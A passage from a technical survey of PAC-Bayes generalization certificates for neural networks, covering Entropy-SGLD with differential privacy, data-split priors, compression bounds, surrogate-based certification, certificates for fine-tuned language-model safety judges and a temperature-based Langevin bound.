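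The inner step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, in the units used for Entropy-SGD, and $\gamma = 1$. In a completely flat direction, the variance of $w'$ after $i$ steps is $(1+1/i)/\beta$, so after 20 steps it is only 5% above the correct value. The original inner loop stopped long before the variance got that close. In steep directions, the large first steps may overshoot.

The outer loop moves $w$ much more slowly than the original algorithm did, which usually started by replacing $w$ with $\mu$. On MNIST, the first outer step now moves $w$ only 0.3% of the way to $\mu$ and adds noise of about 0.005 to each weight.

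The privacy level follows from the range of the loss. Replacing one example changes $\hat R(w')$ by at most $L_{\max}/n$ at every $w'$, so it changes $F_\gamma(w)$ by at most $\beta L_{\max}/n$. The exponential mechanism then gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\beta_{\text{out}}\,\beta\,L_{\max}}{n} = \frac{2\cdot 1\cdot 245\cdot 4}{60{,}000} \approx 0.0327.$$

This makes $n\varepsilon^2 = 64$. The earlier theorem adds 128 nats, or 0.0021 after dividing by $n$, and the tighter theorem adds about 44 nats at $\delta = 0.05$.

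Dziugaite and Roy describe the increase in the bound as about 0.2 percentage points of error, which is right when the training error is near zero. At a training error of 2%, inverting the binary KL divergence turns the same 0.0021 into about one percentage point.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Dziugaite and Roy compared SGD, SGLD, Entropy-SGD and Entropy-SGLD on two-class MNIST, with true and with random labels. SGD had the lowest training and test error on true labels and overfitted most on random ones. SGLD with thermal noise of 0.05 had almost no generalization gap on either, but its error on true labels was relatively high. At the same noise level, Entropy-SGD reached lower training error than SGLD. With noise of 0.01, it did well on true labels without overfitting random ones, though its test error was higher than SGD's.

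With Entropy-SGLD, both the stochastic network and the single network at $w$ had about 2% test error and almost no generalization gap. The PAC-Bayes bound was roughly 3%. On random labels the method did not overfit, even after thousands of passes through the data. Fully connected networks with 834,601 and 2,385,185 weights gave nearly identical results.

The bound is low partly because the posterior cannot differ much from its prior. The log-ratio of their densities is at most $\beta L_{\max}$, so the KL divergence is at most 980 nats, compared with 5,144 for PAC-Bayes-SGD's 600-unit network. The actual divergence was probably much smaller, since 2% training error and the privacy term alone give a bound of about 3%.

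Plain SGLD at the same privacy level had training and test errors about 3 percentage points higher. Local entropy therefore made better use of the same privacy budget. For both methods, Dziugaite and Roy also computed bounds that need no prior or posterior, because private weights cannot overfit much. The simplest limits the gap between risk and empirical risk to

$$\max\left\{\varepsilon, \sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)/n}\right\} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

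which is about 3.7 percentage points here. A version that improves at low training error gave roughly 4% for Entropy-SGLD and 8% for SGLD.

The table below shows how strict the privacy requirement is. The privacy cost is the sum of the last two terms in the tighter theorem for two-class MNIST, with $\beta_{\text{out}} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The first row is for Entropy-SGLD. The other rows show what Entropy-SGD did at each noise level and what the privacy cost would be if its outer step also had the required noise.

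| Thermal noise | Inner β | ε | Privacy cost | Overfits random labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 245 | 0.033 | 0.0007 | No |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 2.7 | 3.6 | No |
| 0.005 | 80,000 | 10.7 | 57 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 2,000,000 | 267 | 36,000 | Yes |

With noise of 0.01, the network generalizes on both kinds of labels, but the bound is vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy conclude that differential privacy may be too conservative for this purpose and may cause underfitting. Differential privacy protects against the worst pair of training sets, whereas generalization depends on typical ones.

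On ordinary ten-class MNIST, training and test errors were again almost equal, and the bounds exceeded the test error by about 3 percentage points. Test errors ranged from 3% to 8%, which Dziugaite and Roy put at 5 to 10 times the error of SGD. On random labels, a fully connected network overfitted by about 2 points after roughly 1,000 epochs and then no further, while a convolutional network overfitted by less than 1 point.

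CIFAR-10 was harder. With $\beta_{\text{out}} = 1$ and the original scope of 0.03, test error fell below 30% only at values of $\beta$ where the bounds were vacuous. Raising the scope to 3 let test error fall below 30% at a smaller $\beta$, but overfitting on random labels then began at a $\beta$ of about 200 instead of 50,000.

Dziugaite and Roy got better results by shifting noise from the inner loop to the outer one. Since $\varepsilon$ depends only on the product $\beta_{\text{out}}\beta$, they fixed this product at 2,000 and lowered $\beta_{\text{out}}$ to 0.004, which allowed $\beta = 500{,}000$. The training error was then about 6%, the test error 19% and the bound 32%. Here $\varepsilon = 0.32$, and the privacy term in the earlier theorem accounts for nearly all of the gap between 6% and 32%.

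### The convergence assumption

All these PAC-Bayes bounds assume $w$ is an exact sample from the exponential mechanism, but Entropy-SGLD only approaches that distribution. The theorem behind the experiments guarantees that, for any tolerance, the bound holds up to that tolerance after some number of steps. That number is unknown and can depend on the training set. The reported figures use a tolerance of zero.

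The companion paper on private priors gives a way to see how much this matters. Suppose that the actual $w$ lies within a distance of $D$ prior standard deviations of an exactly private vector, measured over all the weights together. For a Gibbs posterior, the extra cost is then at most about

$$\frac{D^2}{2} + D\sqrt{2\beta L_{\max}}\ \text{ nats.}$$

The printed proof relies on a lemma that is true only for a single weight, but bounding the shift in the posterior's mean gives nearly the same formula. No available test can measure $D$. For the two-class network, $D = 10$ means an average discrepancy of only 0.03 standard deviations per weight, but it would add about 490 nats and raise the bound from 3% to 4.7%. At $D = 100$, or 0.28 standard deviations per weight, the bound would be about 21%.

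A more basic problem is that the printed algorithm's target distribution does not exist. Because the loss never exceeds 4, local entropy is bounded below for all $w$. The density $e^{\beta_{\text{out}}F_\gamma(w)}$ therefore has infinite mass over the weight space, and the weights can drift forever. Multiplying it by a Gaussian, which amounts to adding weight decay, would fix this without changing $\varepsilon$. Dziugaite and Roy mention that option, but their printed update does not include it.

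Estimating the KL divergence requires a further assumption, that SGLD has converged. For a local Gibbs posterior $Q$, the divergence equals $-\beta\hat R(Q) - \ln\mathbb{E}_{P_w}[e^{-\beta\hat R}]$. Drawing weights from the Gaussian prior gives a safe estimate of the second term, because the estimate is usually too high. The first term requires samples from $Q$, which Dziugaite and Roy obtained with another run of SGLD. If that run has not converged, it will tend to overestimate the posterior's training loss and so underestimate the KL divergence.

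In the companion paper, Dziugaite and Roy avoided this by replacing the first term with zero, which can only increase the estimate. For ten-class MNIST, they ran SGLD at $\beta = 1{,}000$ to choose the centre of a Gaussian prior, then ran SGLD with that prior at a higher $\beta$. At $\beta = 3{,}000$, the test error was 12% and the bound was 21%. At $\beta = 100{,}000$, the test error fell to 6%, but the bound rose to 65% because random draws from the prior almost never hit the low-loss weights that dominate the average.

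Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge the gap and call their bounds optimistic, but they defend reporting them on three grounds. First, they ran SGLD far beyond the point where it appeared to have converged. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the runs were about 20 times as long as the training error usually took to settle. Second, the test error almost never exceeded a bound in their experiments, and many such cases would have counted against the assumption. Third, they think the numbers show what a rigorous method might achieve after a major advance in private optimization.

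The last point is reasonable, but the first two are weak evidence. A stable training error does not show that the distribution of the weights has stopped changing. The absence of violations proves little when the bound is loose, and the companion paper acknowledges that this looseness may have hidden the effects of incomplete convergence.

The best CIFAR-10 result suggests that the training run was less private than the calculation assumed. With a training error of 6%, $\varepsilon = 0.32$ and a negligible KL divergence, the tighter theorem gives a bound of about 17%, which is below the measured test error of 19%. A KL divergence of around 860 nats would remove the contradiction, but the reported bound would then have been 33.5% instead of 32%. The published figures are rounded, so this is not conclusive, but weaker privacy is still the most likely explanation.

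### Privacy after a finite number of steps

One could avoid the assumption by proving that the weights are private after the number of steps actually taken. The analyses available in 2018 gave SGLD approximate privacy, but Dziugaite and Roy judged the trade-off between privacy and accuracy too poor because these analyses ignored convergence. The results from 2025 and 2026 described here do not remove the need for the assumption either.

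Running a sampler for a long time does not guarantee privacy in general. *Faster Differentially Private Samplers via Rényi Divergence Analysis of Discretized Langevin MCMC* (2020) cites simple examples in which a standard sampling algorithm remains non-private after any polynomial number of steps. *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees* (2021) points out that closeness to a private distribution in KL divergence or Wasserstein distance does not imply pure privacy either. The PAC-Bayes argument only requires the prior's centre to be near a private one, which is a weaker condition but still needs a proof.

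The problem is much easier when the losses are convex. *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025) derives privacy guarantees for the final weights of noisy SGD in this case. *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models* (2026) still describes exact sampling from the exponential mechanism as "rarely feasible". It works with a target that has a single peak, which Langevin sampling can handle, but the loss of a neural network does not have this shape.

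Entropy-SGLD's bound requires an $\varepsilon$ that falls as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. Two results from 2025 cover non-convex losses, but neither provides an $\varepsilon$ that small. *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (2025) covers SGLD after finitely many steps, but its general guarantee for the final weights does not improve with $n$, and the paper leaves the true dependence on $n$ as an open problem.

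*An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) shows that for smooth non-convex losses, the privacy loss levels off during training if the weights stay within a bounded region. However, this limit grows with the square of the region's diameter, and part of it does not shrink with more data if the step size and noise level are fixed.

*Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (2025) addresses a different obstacle by converting approximate privacy into pure privacy, but the conversion requires a strong approximate guarantee. Even a suitable theorem for SGLD would not cover Entropy-SGLD directly, because Entropy-SGLD's outer loop follows a biased gradient estimate from the 20 inner steps. Dziugaite and Roy leave the error in that estimate out of the bound.

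## Tighter certificates through better priors and objectives

Neither PAC-Bayes-SGD nor Entropy-SGLD gives a bound that is both small and proven. Someone who wants one can change the prior, the set of networks that the posterior covers, or the training objective, which matters least.

### Four training objectives

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, compared four objectives on ordinary ten-class MNIST. Write $c = [\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)]/n$ for the right-hand side of Maurer's theorem, and $\tilde R(Q)$ for a cross-entropy loss that has been capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The objectives are

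$$\text{classic:}\quad \tilde R(Q) + \sqrt{c/2}$$

$$\text{quadratic:}\quad \left(\sqrt{\tilde R(Q) + c/2} + \sqrt{c/2}\right)^2$$

$$\text{lambda:}\quad \frac{\tilde R(Q)}{1-t/2} + \frac{c}{t(1-t/2)}, \qquad 0 < t < 2$$

$$\text{variational Bayes:}\quad \tilde R(Q) + \nu\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{n}$$

The classic objective is essentially that of PAC-Bayes-SGD and is loose when error rates are small. The quadratic objective instead uses $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge (p-q)^2/(2p)$, which is tighter than the inequality used to derive the classic objective when $p < 1/4$. This gives $R \le \hat R + \sqrt{2Rc}$, and solving for $\sqrt R$ yields the formula above.

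The lambda objective replaces $\sqrt{2Rc}$ with the upper bound $tR/2 + c/t$, where $t$ is adjusted during training. At the best $t$, it equals the quadratic objective, so any difference between their results comes from the optimization.

The variational objective comes from Bayesian statistics, where it is used to approximate the Bayesian posterior. With a small weight $\nu$ on the KL divergence, the objective is not an upper bound on anything.

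For a training error of 2% and $c = 0.001$, the classic formula gives 4.2%, the quadratic formula 2.74% and exact inversion of the binary KL divergence 2.69%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the classic and quadratic formulas only for training. Like Dziugaite and Roy, they computed every certificate by exact inversion to bound the error rate. The training objective therefore affects the certificate only through the posterior that training finds.

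The next table gives their results with a prior centred on the random initialization. The fully connected network has two hidden layers of 600 units, and the convolutional network has four layers. The test errors are for the stochastic network.

| Objective | Fully connected: test error | KL/n (nats) | Certificate | Convolutional: test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 9.2% | 0.138 | 31.6% | 5.1% | 21.7% |
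| Lambda | 7.3% | 0.186 | 32.8% | 4.0% | 22.0% |
| Classic | 14.1% | 0.081 | 33.0% | 8.7% | 22.8% |
| Variational Bayes | 2.9% | 0.686 | 55.2% | 1.5% | 36.5% |

The variational objective has by far the lowest test error and the worst certificate, because it lets the posterior move much further from the prior. The other three certificates are within 1.5 percentage points of each other, although their test errors differ by a factor of two.

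García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, looked for a better objective. One of their proposals is the formula $\hat R + c + \sqrt{2\hat R c}$, which is always tighter than the quadratic one. Another needs no approximation. If $q$ is the empirical risk and $p$ the certificate, then $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = c$, and differentiating both sides gives

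$$dp = \frac{\left(\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} - \ln\frac qp\right)dq + dc}{\frac{1-q}{1-p} - \frac qp}.$$

Gradient descent can therefore minimize the exact certificate even though it has no closed formula. The gradient's direction depends on the relative weight of the two terms in the numerator. For Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network, with $q = 0.028$ and $p = 0.161$, the exact weight on $dq$ is 1.9 times that on $dc$. The square-root bound gives a ratio of 0.87, so it penalizes the KL divergence about twice as heavily as the exact certificate does.

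Rescaling the cross-entropy distorts the balance further. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues cap it at $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$ and divide by that number, which makes the loss much smaller than the error rate it replaces. García-Pérez and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the loss by a running estimate of the ratio of the error rate to the loss.

On the same fully connected architecture, this correction lowered the certificate from 42.5% to 34.5% for the quadratic objective and from 35.6% to 32.5% for the exact gradient. They then tuned an extra weight on the KL divergence for each of the three objectives they tested, and all three reached 31.5%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had obtained practically the same figure with the quadratic objective. A better objective reduces the need for tuning, but the prior and the form of the posterior seem to limit how tight the certificate can get.

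That limit is restrictive on CIFAR-10. With a prior that uses no data, the best result from García-Pérez and colleagues certified an error rate of at most 73.8%, compared with 90% for random guessing. This was for a small network with 9,946 weights, and the bounds were vacuous for networks with nine or more layers. The 2026 conference version, *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks*, still presents these as the first bounds on the error rate for CIFAR-10 without a data-dependent prior.

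### Training the prior on part of the data

The theorem requires the prior to be independent only of the examples that appear in the bound. One can therefore train a network on $m$ of the $n$ examples, centre the prior on its weights, and compute the bound on the other $n-m$. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) writes the resulting certificate as

$$R(Q) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\hat R_{\text{rest}}(Q)\;\middle|\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_m) + \ln(2\sqrt{n-m}/\delta)}{n-m}\right),$$

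where $P_m$ is the trained prior and $\hat R_{\text{rest}}$ is the average loss on the remaining examples. No privacy argument is necessary, and the posterior may still train on all $n$ examples.

The KL divergence shrinks because the prior already contains most of what the network learns. For Gaussians of equal width, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. Training on all the data usually ends much closer to weights trained on half of it than to random weights. The drawback is that the bound divides by $n-m$ instead of $n$.

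To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that each of $n = 10{,}000$ examples contributes a noisy vector and that training averages these vectors. The prior is centred at the average of the first $m$ vectors, and the posterior at the average of all $n$. The expected squared distance between these averages is proportional to $1/m - 1/n$. We choose the scale so that the KL divergence is $10^6(1/m - 1/n)$ nats, and assume that a prior chosen without data would give 2,000 nats. The training error is 5% throughout, and $\delta = 0.025$.

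| Examples for the prior | Examples for the bound | KL (nats) | Right-hand side c | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.201 | 30.0% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 0.101 | 20.7% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.022 | 10.9% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 25 | 0.017 | 10.0% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 11 | 0.019 | 10.4% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 1 | 0.077 | 18.1% |

The KL divergence per remaining example is $100/m$, so it falls steadily as the prior gets more data. The confidence term, about 7 to 9 nats, is negligible at first but dominates when few examples remain. With fewer than 500 examples, the prior's centre would be so noisy that a prior chosen without data would be better.

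*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* gives the general condition for linear bounds. With a random split and the best prior in each case, using data helps on average if the expected KL divergence per example falls by more than

$$\ln\frac1\delta\left(\frac{1}{n-m} - \frac1n\right).$$

If the prior instead depends on the examples that SGD processes first, the condition has another term, because the training error on the remaining examples may differ from the average.

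Such a split can give a tighter bound than even a prior designed with full knowledge of the data source. For a fixed learning rule, the best prior of that kind is the average of the posteriors over all possible training sets. The same paper constructs a case in which this prior fails. A linear classifier learns from 100 examples whose inputs consist mostly of noise, with a step size that shrinks as $1/t$. The noise in the first few examples therefore has a large effect on the final weights, and a prior fixed in advance cannot account for it. The expected bound is above 1 without data in the prior, but about 0.15 when the prior may depend on the first 24 examples.

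Real networks behave similarly. In the paper's experiment, two SGD runs started from the same initialization and used the same batches at the start, but one trained on the whole training set and the other on only the first part of it. They ended much closer together than independent runs usually do. Much of SGD's unpredictability therefore comes from its early steps. With a posterior centred on the SGD weights, the best MNIST bound was about 11%.

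Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior on half of MNIST and kept everything else the same.

| Objective | Fully connected: test error | Certificate | Convolutional: test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2.02% | 2.79% | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| Lambda | 1.96% | 3.54% | 1.06% | 1.86% |
| Classic | 2.30% | 2.84% | 1.23% | 1.66% |
| Variational Bayes | 1.79% | 9.68% | 1.04% | 5.38% |
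| Ordinary training | 1.52% | none | 0.92% | none |

The best certificate for the fully connected network fell from 31.6% to 2.8%, a far larger change than any objective produced. On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer network had a certificate of 19.5% when half the data was used for the prior and 16.7% when 70% was.

These certificates seem slightly too low. They match the printed training errors and KL terms only if the formula divides by the size of the whole training set, when it should divide by the number of examples not used to choose the prior. Correcting this would raise the best MNIST certificate from 1.55% to about 1.7% and the best CIFAR-10 certificate from 16.7% to about 17.6%.

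Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used the certificate to choose hyperparameters, which would normally require a separate validation set. This loosens the certificate only slightly, since choosing among even 42 million settings would add only 18 nats. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, settings with lower certificates tended to have lower test error.

### The held-out data objection

García-Pérez and colleagues object that on harder tasks this procedure amounts to an ordinary train-test split with added complexity. The learning happens when the prior is trained, the posterior barely differs from the prior, and the remaining data are used only to test the result.

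On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer network at the centre of a prior trained on 70% of the data had a test error of 14.9%. Training the posterior with the classic objective gave a stochastic network with a test error of 14.75% and a certificate of 16.7%. A plain test-set bound would be tighter. For a single network with an error of 14.9% on 15,000 held-out images, it would be about 15.7% at the same confidence, and it would apply to the network without noise in its weights.

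Training the posterior sometimes reduces the error further. For a nine-layer network with half of the data used to train the prior, the lambda objective reduced the error from 25.2% to 23.1%. But its certificate was 37.3%, while simply testing the network at the prior's centre would have given a certificate of about 26%.

Recent results follow the same pattern. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) trained a stochastic ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, using 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training data to learn the prior. The test error was 11.3%, and the certificate was 14.0%, which is lower than the 2020 figure. The KL divergence between the posterior and the prior was only 1.6 nats, so the two were almost the same.

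*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* accepts part of the objection and recommends training on most of the data and testing on a small held-out fraction if the aim is the smallest possible bound. It argues, however, that such a test only certifies that a network generalizes, without explaining why. A PAC-Bayes bound with a data-split prior also measures how well the end of training can be predicted from the beginning.

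This is a good reason to study such bounds, but it doesn't give a user with plenty of labelled data a reason to prefer them to a test set. The bounds have a practical advantage when labels are scarce, because the posterior can learn from every example. That advantage matters only if the posterior improves on the prior by more than the KL divergence adds to the bound.

### Compressed networks

García-Pérez and colleagues argue that bounds are weak when the prior does not use data because the KL divergence grows with the number of weights, even when the data determine far fewer directions in weight space. Compression addresses this by describing the trained network in as few bits as possible.

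Suppose a decoding program, fixed before anyone sees the training data, can rebuild a network from a string of $\ell$ bits. A prior can then give that network a probability of roughly $2^{-\ell}$. If the posterior puts all its probability on this network, the KL divergence is about $\ell \ln 2$ nats, plus a small term for encoding the length. The bound applies to a single network, with no noise in the weights.

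This leaves room for very few bits. The 5,144 nats of Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network equal about 930 bytes, while storing its weights at ordinary precision takes 1.9 megabytes.

Zhou and colleagues (2019) used compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet. According to Pitas, they removed most of the weights of a trained network and encoded the rest at limited precision, which they represented with random noise. Their ImageNet bounds were loose, and their MNIST bound was 46%. Pitas also points out that the certified network's weights do not resemble the original ones even on average, so one can infer little from the bound about the network before compression.

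Lotfi and colleagues (2022) built compression into training by restricting the weights to a low-dimensional subspace. They set $w = w_0 + Av$, where $w_0$ and the matrix $A$ are fixed, and learned only the short vector $v$. After training, they rounded the entries of $v$ to a few values and encoded them compactly. The decoder can regenerate $A$ from a random seed, so only the bits needed for $v$ enter the bound.

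In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues extended the approach to language models with a method called SubLoRA. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin trainable matrices. SubLoRA also restricts these additions to a random subspace. To keep the cross-entropy bounded, they mix a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction. Their guarantee covers the next-token loss of the compressed model with these smoothed predictions. It does not cover conventionally trained models or the truth of the text a model generates.

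### Certifying the original network through a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues offer a way to certify a network that nobody has compressed or randomized. They first find a simpler surrogate $h$ with a good bound of its own, then compare it with the target network $f$ on unlabelled examples. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$R(f) \le R(h) + \Pr[f \text{ and } h \text{ disagree}].$$

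The surrogate's certificate bounds the first term, and a standard binomial bound on the observed disagreements limits the second. The target can have any architecture and training method, as long as it was not trained on the examples used for the comparison.

The target networks had test errors of 0.50% on MNIST and 5.84% on CIFAR-10. All bounds in the table hold with 99% confidence.

| Surrogate | MNIST: surrogate's bound | Target's bound | CIFAR-10: surrogate's bound | Target's bound |
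|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes | 2.28% | 4.83% | 14.04% | 28.13% |
| Compressed (SubLoRA) | 2.45% | 3.45% | 20.15% | 35.06% |

The bounds for the targets are much larger than those for the surrogates, and on CIFAR-10 they are five to six times the target's test error. The surrogate is less accurate than the target, so the target is right in many of the cases where the two disagree, but these cases still increase the target's bound.

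The best surrogate was a network trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest, an approach that needs neither PAC-Bayes theory nor compression. It gave bounds on the target's error of 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10. If the roughly 9,000 comparison images for CIFAR-10 had labels, testing the target on them directly would give a bound of about 6.5%, so the method is useful mainly when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are expensive.

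Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Each surrogate used a SubLoRA adapter of about 2 kilobytes. Their loss cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010, but its bound was 0.152, close to the maximum.

### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

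Fine-tuning offers a better starting point because the prior can include everything the model has already learned. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. They freeze an existing safety classifier, such as Llama Guard, and train a tiny adapter for a new set of guidelines. The decoder contains the frozen model, so only the adapter's bits count toward the bound.

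In the smallest version of the method, LoRA-GT, each layer of the model has one trainable number. Llama-Guard-3-8B has 32 layers, so at two bits per number these take 64 bits. Earlier adapters of this kind also stored a 16-bit scale for each layer, which added 512 bits. LoRA-GT uses one 16-bit scale for all layers, which brings the total to 80 bits.

The saving matters because safety data are limited. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of 10,000 training examples. With their formula and $\delta = 0.05$, a description of 576 bits gives a certificate of about 21%, and one of 80 bits gives about 14%. Lamb and colleagues tested five safety classifiers on four benchmarks with two losses. LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 cases, with little drop in accuracy. Adapter size affected the certificate more than the frozen model's size did.

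Their theorem is equivalent to inverting the binary KL divergence, with a slightly different confidence term, so the improvement comes from the shorter description. In effect this is a data-split prior, with the pre-training data as the first part of the split. As with other data-split priors, the frozen model must be independent of the examples used for the certificate, so the bound is invalid if those examples were in its training data.

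The guarantee covers the deployed judge if it is the compressed version. It bounds how often the judge disagrees with the reference labels on answers from one fixed system. A new generating model, system prompt or mix of user questions changes the distribution and requires a new certificate.

Researchers are extending such bounds to other ways of adapting language models. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) treats the prompt as the thing being learned. Prompts are discrete, but so many are possible that a uniform prior can give vacuous bounds when examples are few, so the paper uses more informative priors. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses training in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones.

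## Bounding the error of Langevin training from its temperature

The certificates so far required an unusual training procedure, such as optimizing a distribution over weights or compressing the network. Langevin training is ordinary gradient descent with added noise, and the user sets its temperature in advance. If the temperature alone limited how closely the weights could fit the training set, one could bound the generalization gap without any further optimization.

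### Waiting for the Gibbs posterior

The Gibbs posterior is easier to analyze than a training run, so an obvious plan is to run SGLD until its weights are nearly a sample from that posterior. In *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017) worked out how long this takes. Their proof has three parts.

1. SGLD follows the continuous Langevin process. The distance between the two distributions grows in proportion to the elapsed time and shrinks with the step size and the minibatch error.
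2. The continuous process approaches the Gibbs posterior exponentially fast. The rate depends on the spectral gap $\lambda_*$, a measure of how quickly the process forgets its starting point.
3. The Gibbs posterior is stable. Replacing one training example changes its expected loss on any example by at most the order of $(\beta+d)^2/(\lambda_* n)$.

One therefore chooses a training time long enough to make the second part small, then a step size small enough to do the same for the first. To reach a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the step size must be at most $(\varepsilon/\ln(1/\varepsilon))^4$, which is 0.0000036 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about $2\times10^{-11}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Raginsky and colleagues suggest a minibatch at least as large as the reciprocal of the step size. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 280,000 examples, more than MNIST contains.

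The theorem also assumes that the gradient changes at a bounded rate and, far from the origin, pushes the weights back toward it. Weight decay ensures the second condition if the original loss has a bounded slope.

The main obstacle is the spectral gap $\lambda_*$, because the paper's general estimate allows $1/\lambda_*$ to grow exponentially with $\beta + d$. When the loss has several separate valleys, exponential growth in $\beta$ is unavoidable, because the process has to climb out of one valley to reach another. The time to cross a barrier of height $h$ is roughly proportional to $e^{\beta h}$. At $\beta = 60{,}000$, a barrier of only 0.001 gives a factor of about $10^{26}$.

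The dependence on $d$ can sometimes be avoided. Raginsky and colleagues consider a smoothed loss closely related to the one in Entropy-SGD, with the inner integral restricted to a ball of radius $r$. For this loss, $1/\lambda_*$ is at most $e^{4\beta\gamma r^2}/(\beta\gamma)$, which does not depend on the number of weights. But for $\beta = 245$, $\gamma = 1$ and $r = 1$, this bound is still about $10^{423}$.

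A follow-up paper, *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (2017), improved the rates. Its bound for SGLD is on the order of $d^7/(\lambda^5\varepsilon^5)$ gradient evaluations, where $\lambda$ is the spectral gap of the discrete algorithm. With $d = 471{,}000$ weights, $d^7$ alone is about $5\times10^{39}$.

Perfect convergence would not produce a useful certificate either. With $\lambda_* = 1$, 471,000 weights and 60,000 examples, the stability term in the third part is about 3.7 million before constants. The theorem also bounds an average over training sets, whereas a certificate must hold with a stated confidence for the training set actually used.

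### The second-law argument

In *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) use the Gibbs posterior only as a reference point, so they don't need to wait for the process to reach it.

Let the prior $P$ be a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Draw the initial weights from $P$ and train by the continuous Langevin process from the first section, in which this prior acts as weight decay. The Gibbs posterior $G_\beta$ is a stationary distribution of this process, so weights that start with this distribution keep it. Let $Q_t$ be the distribution of the weights at time $t$, so $Q_0 = P$.

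The argument starts from a general fact about random processes with a fixed transition rule. The KL divergence from a stationary distribution never increases:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,G_\beta) \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,G_\beta).$$

We can see why by comparing two runs of the process, one starting from a point drawn from $P$ and the other from a point drawn from $G_\beta$. Each run gives a pair of points, the starting point and the position at time $t$. Both runs follow the same transition rule, so the KL divergence between the two distributions of pairs equals the divergence between the starting distributions. Discarding the starting points can't increase the divergence, and it leaves $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|G_\beta)$. When the stationary distribution is uniform, the inequality means that entropy never falls, which is the second law of thermodynamics.

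PAC-Bayes theory needs the divergence from $P$, not from $G_\beta$. Since $\ln(g_\beta/p) = -\beta\hat R - \ln Z_\beta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,G_\beta) - \beta\hat R(Q_t) - \ln Z_\beta.$$

By the same formula, the divergence at the start is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,G_\beta) = \beta\hat R(P) + \ln Z_\beta.$$

Using this as the limit on $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|G_\beta)$ makes the intractable $\ln Z_\beta$ cancel, which leaves

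$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P) \le \beta\big[\hat R(P) - \hat R(Q_t)\big] \le \beta\hat R(P).$$

The last step requires only that the loss is nonnegative. The divergence from the initial distribution is therefore at most $\beta$ nats per unit decrease in training loss.

Inserting this into the square-root PAC-Bayes bound gives the result. Write $R_{01}$ and $\hat R_{01}$ for the error rates on new data and on the training set, since the loss that drives training may be a different one. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set,

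$$R_{01}(Q_t) - \hat R_{01}(Q_t) \le \sqrt{\frac{\beta\hat R(P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Strictly, if the initial loss comes from the training data, the confidence term should be $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$, as in Maurer's theorem. At $n = 60{,}000$ this adds about 6 nats to a total in the thousands.

The number of weights, the length of training and the size of the gradients don't appear in the bound. If the network initially gives two classes about equal probability, its initial logistic loss is about $\ln 2 = 0.693$. For 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit on the gap is then 0.59 at $\beta = n$ and 0.19 at $\beta = n/10$. The first limit is useless because guessing between two classes has an error rate of 0.5.

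On random labels the true error rate is 0.5, so at $\beta = n/10$ the average training error must stay above about 0.31 however long training lasts. Even a network with millions of weights cannot memorize a randomly labeled training set at this temperature. But the limit on the gap is just as large for true labels as for random ones.

### Conditions

The bound depends on several conditions, and ordinary training violates most of them.

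- Time is continuous. With finite steps, the Gibbs posterior is generally no longer a stationary distribution.
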